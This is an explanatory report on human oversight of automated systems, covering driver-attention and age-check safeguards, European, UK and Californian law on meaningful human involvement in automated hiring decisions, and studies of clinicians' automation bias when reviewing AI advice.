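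If a flag only applies the restrictions for minors until the user proves their age, an adult flagged by mistake loses some time or privacy. Closing that adult's account would be much more serious.

An older friend or relative can help someone get past any of these methods by lending an account or document or by showing their own face, and a determined teenager can move to a service that doesn't check age. A check at registration is especially weak against a borrowed account because it happens only once, whereas a car monitors its driver throughout the trip. A service that keeps estimating age from behaviour can detect a change of user, and it can avoid rechecking everyone by asking for new proof only when the evidence suggests such a change.

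### How much inconvenience people will accept

Reminders and age checks both inconvenience many honest people in order to stop a smaller number of others. Nobody can specify in advance how much inconvenience people will tolerate, but Mueller and colleagues' results suggest that it depends on more than the total amount of annoyance. Regular users of partial automation find reminders mildly annoying and lockouts far worse. Drivers in the study responded by learning exactly what would prevent a lockout, which was a small movement of the wheel when the system used a torque sensor.

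The quickest way to end an interruption should be to do what the safeguard is meant to encourage. If looking at the road ends a warning, an annoyed driver has an incentive to look at the road, provided that the camera can't easily be fooled. An age check should let adults prove they are over 18 faster than they could borrow someone else's account, and without revealing their names if possible. If a service demands a passport from every adult, honest customers have as much reason as underage ones to look for a way around the check.

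Designers can also cut unnecessary interruptions. In the Autopilot study, a sensor that recognised a resting hand could have prevented about half of the first-stage reminders while still alerting anyone who had let go of the wheel. The remaining reminders would have been more likely to reach drivers who had let go, and the manufacturer could have made them firmer without annoying as many attentive drivers.

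Such a change is best judged by the behaviour it is supposed to affect. For cars, that means measuring how long drivers look away over whole journeys, several weeks after they get the car, when they have had time to learn the timing. A companion app provider would need an independent estimate of how many minors still use the adult version, because its own count of blocked accounts leaves out everyone who got through. It should also find out how many adults abandoned the check halfway. Some will have given up on the product, and others will have found another way in.

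## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

The law on automated decisions has to define how much a manager must do with a machine's recommendation before the decision counts as the manager's own. This is harder than checking whether a driver is looking at the road, which a car can do.

### Oversight as a duty and as a boundary

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk and requires providers to build it so that people can oversee it. Even with good reviewers, the provider and the employer must still meet the Act's other requirements.

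Other laws restrict automated decisions only if no person had real influence on them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does this for significant decisions, and the UK has its own version.

The legal distinction between automated and human decisions gives employers an incentive to make human review a formality. Suppose an employer's software gives 600 job applications a low score. Reading each one for five minutes would take 50 hours. The employer could instead let the software reject them, tell the applicants so, and review the cases of those who object. If 5% object and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 10 hours. But a manager who glances at each application for five seconds and clicks "reject" needs only 50 minutes. As long as nobody checks what the manager did, the rejections pass as human decisions, and the employer avoids the duties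 that come with automation.

Applicants rejected this way are worse off than if the decision had been openly automated, because they get neither a real review nor the right to ask for one.

### The red, amber and green candidates

A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the UK regulator's findings on recruitment, is a good test of the different laws. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and lets the hiring manager see the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

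The ICO frequently saw evidence of this pattern. Employers told it that managers reviewed the scores and picked candidates by hand, but the employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers with many applications from relying too heavily on the scores. The sample of about 30 employers is too small to show how common the problem is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

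### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some of the measures can be part of the product, and the provider can leave others for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things:

- They must understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults. A hiring manager would need to know, for example, that bad audio lowers a candidate's score.
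- They must remain aware of automation bias. A provider could go further and hide the score until the manager has read the answers, but Article 14 doesn't specifically demand that.
- They must interpret the output correctly. A manager who sees "60%" should know whether it is a probability, a rank or a share of the available points.
- They must be able to decide against using the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
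- They must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. For a hiring tool, this would mean suspending the scoring.

Article 14 has a stricter rule that applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database, but not to hiring. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

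Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system. These duties depend on information from the companies that supply the technology. Many hiring tools now run on a general-purpose language model from another company, and Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, warn that the tool's provider may not get the technical details it needs from that company. The employer may then struggle to oversee the tool because the provider doesn't fully understand it either.

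Employers don't have to comply with these two articles yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Once the duties apply, they will cover the whole hiring tool, so red and green candidates will formally have the same protection. The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, but never those that profile people, so the employer can't avoid the duties by adding a reviewer.

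It is less clear that the manager's glance would break the rules. Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. If the tool displays every answer and lets the manager override every score, the provider may have done enough, even if the manager never opens a red file. The employer is at greater legal risk under Article 26, particularly if the provider's instructions call for a review of every candidate. "Necessary support" could also reasonably be read to include enough time. But neither article plainly requires a person to read each application.

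### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 already applies to employers. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that organisations relying on an exception must still have suitable safeguards.

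The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, which European regulators have tried to close through guidance. The ICO summarised their position in 2019, when the UK still followed EU law. Reviewers must weigh up and interpret the machine's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and they need the authority and competence to go against it.

On this reading, the software rejected the red candidates and the manager decided about the green ones. The employer therefore needs an exception for the red group. Consent is doubtful, because someone who wants the job can hardly refuse. Contractual necessity is more promising for a very popular employer, because European regulators accept in their guidance that a business with tens of thousands of applications may be unable to produce a shortlist without an automated first sift. A business with 200 applications would find that much harder to argue.

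The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. If the court had agreed, the applicant might have been unable to get a proper explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

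The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans.

The ruling matters for hiring when a separate company scores candidates and sends the employer the result. If a red mark nearly always leads to rejection, the scoring company may be making an automated decision of its own, whatever the manager does afterwards. The ruling is harder to apply to green candidates, whose answers the manager reads only because the software marked them green. It concerned scores that almost always determined the outcome, so it doesn't establish how the law treats a good score that only gets a candidate's answers read. The manager's reading seems more likely to count as the decision, since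 the manager can still reject the candidate.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for violations that included breaking Article 22 and failing to tell drivers enough about its automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low.

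Uber has appealed. It claims that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report. The appeal may therefore have to examine what Uber's staff did before it closed an account, which is also the question about the manager and the red candidates.

### The UK's Article 22A

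Since February 5, 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026) describes a shift from banning such decisions, with limited exceptions, to allowing them with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about significant decisions made this way, let them make representations and challenge the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

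The Act of Parliament leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March 31, gives five criteria. The reviewer should:

1. assess the decision at a point when the assessment can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change it;
4. have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
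5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. An employer that checks one rejection in 20 has made the other 19 automatically, although the spot checks may still be a sensible way to find errors. The employer should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

People who choose the scoring criteria months in advance also don't count as involved, because they can't alter the result for a particular candidate. An appeal doesn't count either, because even if a red candidate appeals successfully, the software still made the original rejection. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from human intervention, which is a review that someone can request after an automated decision.

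Some automatic rejections fall outside the rules because the software makes no real decision. The ICO gives the example of a shop that chooses which payment cards to accept and has a machine apply that choice. Presumably an employer could also automatically reject applicants for a lorry-driving job who have no lorry licence. A red mark is different because the software evaluates the candidate's answers to produce it.

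In the case study, the ICO concludes that the manager "rubber-stamped" the red rejections, which makes them solely automated. A green candidate gets a human decision if the manager weighs up their score, profile and answers. An amber candidate gets one only if the manager reads their answers. One hiring round can therefore contain both kinds of decision, and reviewing the green candidates carefully doesn't make the red rejections human decisions.

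To fix this, the employer can have a recruiter review every candidate's score and answers, with access to other material such as CVs, before deciding. Or it can accept that the software is making some of the decisions and give the affected candidates the legal safeguards. The ICO leaves the choice to employers.

Reading the files may still not be enough if the manager always agrees with the tool. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's earlier advice that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the tool and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. A high rate of agreement alone doesn't prove that the manager failed to assess the output, because the tool may be right most of the time. The employer needs other evidence of what the manager considered, which is one reason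 to keep the record.

The ICO's five criteria are still a draft. The consultation ended on May 29, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to publish a final version in the summer. It apparently hadn't by late November, when the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still called the guidance forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, but according to Mondaq it is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Until then, an employer could argue in court that "meaningful" requires less than the ICO thinks.

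### California's three approaches

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring. To keep a tool outside the rules, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use technology covered by the rules have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

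The manager in the case study probably meets all three conditions for the green candidates. The manager only glances at the red ones, which does not count as analysis, so the business would have to notify those candidates, explain the tool's role on request and, in some circumstances, let them opt out. An earlier draft of the regulations also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human decision. That wording could have included the green candidates, since the manager read their applications because they were marked green, but the regulator dropped it.

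A California law of September 30, 2026, covers only firing by AI alone, so it doesn't help job applicants. As with the word "solely" in Article 22, someone has to determine how much a manager must do before the AI is no longer acting alone.

For health insurance, the state's Physicians Make Decisions Act, as it is often called, has barred AI tools since January 2025 from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer can't automate the decision and offer an appeal instead.

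The insurance law is also asymmetrical, because it lets insurers approve treatment automatically. A similar rule for hiring would let software send candidates rated green straight to an interview but require a qualified person to study every file rated red. The manager in the case study instead spends the most time on the people the tool favoured.

### How the answers differ

The boundary laws agree fairly well on who made each decision but differ on what the employer owes a candidate whom the software rejected. The AI Act's requirements don't depend on who made the decision.

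| Law | Green candidates, whose answers the manager reads | Red candidates, whom the manager rejects after a glance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | High-risk system, oversight required | Same duties, and a glance is not clearly a breach |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human decision, though the SCHUFA ruling leaves some doubt | Automated decision, unlawful unless an exception applies |
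| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Human decision | Automated decision, generally lawful with safeguards |
| California privacy rules | Human decision | Automated decision, with notice, access and sometimes an opt-out |
| California's insurance law, if it covered hiring | Software could decide | Qualified person must examine the file |

An employer with offices in London and Paris could therefore run the same hiring round lawfully in London but unlawfully in Paris. In London, it would probably satisfy Article 22A if it told the red candidates that software had rejected them and offered them a human review. In Paris, it would also need one of the three exceptions. If the manager properly read every file, the round would count as having meaningful human involvement in both cities.

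### Where "meaningful" came from

The word "meaningful" was prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons before privacy regulators adopted it for automated decisions. In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It worried that a government could claim to have a human in control if a soldier pressed a button whenever a computer prompted them to, with no understanding of the target.

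*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If a commander's reason for an attack disappears because civilians have entered the area, the weapon should not attack. The second, tracing, requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one identifiable person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that they are responsible for its effects.

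The red rejections do badly on both counts. The employer wants people who can do the job, but it will reject a red candidate whose answers show they can, because nobody reads the answers. The manager who clicks the button may not know how the tool produces its scores, and the people who do know that don't know the candidate exists.

However, neither condition requires a person to review each case. A fully automated tool could satisfy both if it reliably reflected the employer's good reasons and a competent person took responsibility for it. Its rejections would still be classed as automated under the UK guidance, because designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. The philosophical account is about whether people control what the system does, while the privacy rules also protect an applicant's interest in having someone consider their case.

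### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, thinks oversight laws can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, a claim that depends on experiments with human reviewers.

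If Green is right, the policies fail to catch errors and also legitimise systems that governments perhaps shouldn't use at all, because an agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The official then takes the blame when something goes wrong, even though somebody else chose and built the algorithm.

The same could happen in hiring. Even a manager who reads every red file will reject good candidates if the tool provides only its own garbled transcripts. The decisions might well count as human under the boundary laws, and the employer would have a record to prove it.

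Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, not to let algorithms decide without people. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it. Public approval makes less sense for a private employer's hiring software, but a regulator could demand the same evidence.

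The best reply to Green is that a law can require oversight without accepting it as an excuse for a bad system. The AI Act has separate requirements for risk management, data quality and accuracy, so a provider can't defend an inaccurate tool by pointing to the manager who supervises it. Besides spotting errors themselves, people with authority over a system can correct a mistake after an applicant has explained it, or switch the tool off after a run of complaints, and neither task requires them to be vigilant all day. Without the oversight requirement, employers would probably go on using weak tools, and applicants would have nobody to complain to.

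This reply works for laws that make oversight a duty, but it is much less convincing for the boundary laws, where a person's involvement removes other protections. Legislators could fix that by giving people the right to an explanation and an appeal whenever a score had a large influence on the outcome, whether or not a manager took part. An employer could then no longer avoid those protections by paying a manager to glance at the red files. Article 86 of the AI Act goes part of the way by giving people a right to an explanation of significant adverse decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, even when a person was also involved in the decision.

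## How well human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems

Ben Green's case against oversight laws depends on how often people notice a machine's errors. Researchers usually study this by giving people advice that contains known errors and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where specialists can usually establish the right diagnosis. Mistakes are much harder to count in hiring, because an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

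### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

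When the AI suggested the correct category for a mammogram, radiologists at every level of experience chose that category about 80% of the time. Wrong suggestions made all of them less accurate, but experience reduced the effect. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

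Some suggestions made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was, so the result doesn't mean that most of the radiologists would have missed a cancer. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow these suggestions, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies. The experiment also had no group that read the 12 mammograms without advice. If those mammograms happened to be harder than the others, that would explain part of the drop, though hardly all 60 points.

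*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment with a simpler task and an unaided comparison group. Participants classified tissue samples, 85 of the people with recommendations from a biased AI and 84 without. On the ten samples that the bias affected, people who received the recommendations made 2.21 errors on average, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. The people with AI advice still classified nearly eight of the ten samples correctly, perhaps because the samples were easy to judge.

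### Doctors and nurses with faulty advice

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from images whether wounds showed maceration, a softening of the skin caused by moisture. They worked first without AI and then with recommendations, some of them wrong, and made 1,338 decisions in all. A correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, which would turn a 50% chance into about 91%. Wrong recommendations reduced the odds to a comparable degree. Overall, the AI made no clear difference to accuracy, but that result depends on how many of the recommendations were wrong.

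The quality of the advice mattered more than who received it. People who performed well without AI had 2.4 times the odds of making a correct decision, and those with long work experience had 1.9 times the odds. Trust in AI had no significant effect, so a hospital probably couldn't find good reviewers by asking who is sceptical of AI.

A language model can give reasons for its advice, which might make errors easier to spot or more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three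 of the six recommendations.

Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have read the faulty advice.

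Both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better without it. An earlier trial of similar design, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests they might not have. In that trial, physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The comparison between trials is rough, but physicians may still have done better with AI advice that was wrong in half of the cases than with no AI advice.

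### How much experience protects reviewers

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from experience than the mammography experiment did. The researchers gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Half of the estimates the residents saw were misleading.

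Residents in the earlier years of training recommended the right next step 77.3% of the time with a sound estimate but only 45.3% with a misleading one. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. When the patient had cancer, the less experienced residents' correct answers fell from 23 of 25 (92%) to 12 of 25 (48%).

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar effect from false alarms on brain scans. The AI had wrongly marked some harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings.

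The type of task may explain why the very experienced radiologists did so much worse with mammograms than the advanced residents did with their cases. The radiologists had to find the evidence in the image themselves, while the residents read written descriptions of what the images showed. The misleading estimates given to the residents also differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so someone who knew the subject could see that they contradicted the description. The advanced residents typically gave the misleading estimates the lowest possible confidence rating.

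### Planted errors and real ones

The AI for the mammograms was simulated, researchers inserted the errors in the advice given to physicians, and a language model wrote the residents' cases. No patient's treatment depended on the answers. Doctors may be more careful when a real person could be harmed, and they can often order another test or ask a colleague.

However, AI errors were unusually common in these experiments, affecting 30% of the main set of mammograms and half of the cases in the studies of physicians and residents. People who keep seeing errors have more reason to become suspicious. Users of a tool that is right for weeks at a time get little practice in disagreeing with it, so reviewers could do worse in everyday work than in the laboratory.

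Experiments also often include too many cases of the disease. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how a high share of cancer cases affects radiologists, using a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, the share is typically below 1%, and a radiologist who has just looked at 100 healthy women may search less hard than one who expects cancer in every second image.

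Evidence from patient care suggests the problem is real, though perhaps smaller than in the mammography experiment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

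Reviewers who see one case at a time can also miss a failure that appears only across many cases, which is the kind the technician in the hiring example was there to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Routine use in hospitals had not revealed the tool's weak performance before an independent evaluation gave it 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

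### Cancer screening with AI

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. According to Sánchez, among all 105,934 women, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of about 29%. Their reading workload fell by 44%, so many mammograms evidently got one human reading instead of two.

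Finding more cancers is less useful if the additional ones would never have caused harm, so the trial's latest results include interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse, but the difference was too uncertain to show that it was better. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have become a problem) or deaths from breast cancer.

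These results are compatible with the mammography experiment. MASAI measured the overall performance of AI-supported screening, not how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong. They may have accepted some of the AI's mistakes and still found more cancers overall, because it was right much more often than it was wrong.

AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez discusses a trial with 685 patients in which software that marked suspicious spots during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. A doctor can look at a marked spot right away, so checking the AI's suggestion takes little effort.

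Checking a diagnosis is harder. In another trial in Sánchez's review, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians seem to have ignored much of its good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. Training may partly explain why the physicians in Pakistan gained much more, but the models and participants also differed.

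### Why review can add errors

People working with AI often do worse than the AI alone, even when the AI helps them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Adding a person typically lowered performance when the AI was better, but the combination typically beat both when the person was better. Combinations tended to do badly at making decisions and well at creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

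Requiring doctors with an AI tool to outperform both unaided doctors and the tool alone sets a demanding standard. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the model helped physicians greatly, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than physicians using it. A hospital deciding whether to give doctors the tool should compare doctors who use it with unaided doctors. To learn whether doctors improve the tool's decisions, it should compare them with the tool alone.

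Simple arithmetic shows how review can make things worse. Suppose a share e of the AI's outputs is wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly changes a share s of the correct outputs. Then

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × s, where e is the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong, c is the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils. In the table, c is assumed to be 40% and s is assumed to be 1%.

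| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 9 | 69 |
| 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 9.9 | 15.9 |

The same reviewer improves a tool that is wrong 10% of the time but worsens one that is wrong 1% of the time. In practice, the reviewer might also catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare. But the calculation weights all errors equally. If the four corrected errors were missed cancers and the ten new ones only caused extra scans, the review could easily be worthwhile.

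### Time, independent information and a first opinion

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workloads, complex tasks and time limits among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. But extra time alone isn't enough to prevent it, since the physicians given faulty advice from ChatGPT had more than 12 minutes per case.

Reviewers' success also depends on whether they have information that the AI lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. They concluded that part of this success probably came from people who already knew answers that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The hiring manager can gain such an advantage by watching an applicant's video instead of reading the tool's transcript.

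Looking for more information doesn't always help reviewers if they start from the AI's answer. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants checked GPT-4's answers through online research and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. People looking up a claim may mostly find material that supports it, or give that material more weight.

A doctor and an AI can keep their judgements independent by diagnosing separately and having someone combine the results. Researchers simulated such groups with more than 2,100 written cases and five AI models, according to ICT&Health's *Collaboration between humans and AI improves the diagnostic process*. The mixed groups showed promise, particularly on open questions with many possible answers. But real doctors would still have to agree on what to do when the AI disagreed with them.

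Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's output may also help reviewers. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that, in experiments with skin diseases, people deferred more to the AI if they saw its explanation first. But the AI's mistakes can still mislead reviewers who have already formed an opinion. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays alone and then saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students).

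People who have already formed an opinion can still change it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) asked 50 US physicians four questions about a patient with chest pain, then let them revise their answers with GPT-4's help. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient in the same scenario.

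The physicians were lucky to get good advice. Initially, 62% had chosen an urgent stress test within two or three days when they should have sent the patient to the emergency department. When Goh and colleagues tried later versions of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the same stress test. That advice would have confirmed the most common mistake, and physicians who had made it would have seen no reason to reconsider when they compared their answer with the AI's.

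### Explanations, confidence scores, training and warnings

Explanations meant to help reviewers judge whether an AI is right can make them worse at catching its errors. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that in the skin disease experiments, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when a language model explained a correct result and fell by about 21% when it explained a wrong one. If these figures are percentage points, the explanations help on average as long as the AI is right more than 62% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, average accuracy rises by 9.6 points even though people catch fewer of the AI's errors, so an average improvement is weak evidence of good oversight.

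Clinicians in the same research resisted wrong advice and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) describes a separate 2023 trial in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians in 13 US states AI predictions with or without explanations. *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that a systematically biased model reduced accuracy by 9.1 points even with explanations. The drop was 2.3 points larger without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

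Showing reviewers arguments for different answers may help them catch errors better than explaining one answer. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

The evidence for confidence scores is more encouraging. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested a related idea in a trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. They reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case,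 an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians in effect got second opinions rather than ChatGPT's own estimate of its confidence. The test also favoured this method, because researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers and other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Several models may make the same real error, and the light could then be green when the advice is wrong.

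Training in AI did not prevent the physicians in Pakistan from following faulty advice, though it may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. There is stronger evidence that skill in the task itself helps. Advanced residents did far better than less experienced ones, and in the skin disease experiments, the people who deferred most to AI were the worst at diagnosing without it. An employer could meet a legal duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias by giving them a course that barely changes what they do.

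Warnings also seem to have little effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A general warning doesn't help them work out which recommendation is wrong. Reviewers may also accept a recommendation even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Dermatologists in another study relied mostly on their own judgement rather than on AI, so acceptance rates for one profession may not apply to another.

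### Losing the ability to work without AI

Automation bias affects decisions people make with AI, while loss of skill shows when they have to work without it. A doctor who rejects every wrong AI suggestion could still get out of practice at finding things unprompted.

The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy. In the clinics that one study examined, the adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI had become routine. Sánchez treats this as a signal rather than proof because the study only compared results before and after AI was introduced, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that finds more adenomas with AI could still find fewer than it did before adopting AI whenever the software is unavailable.

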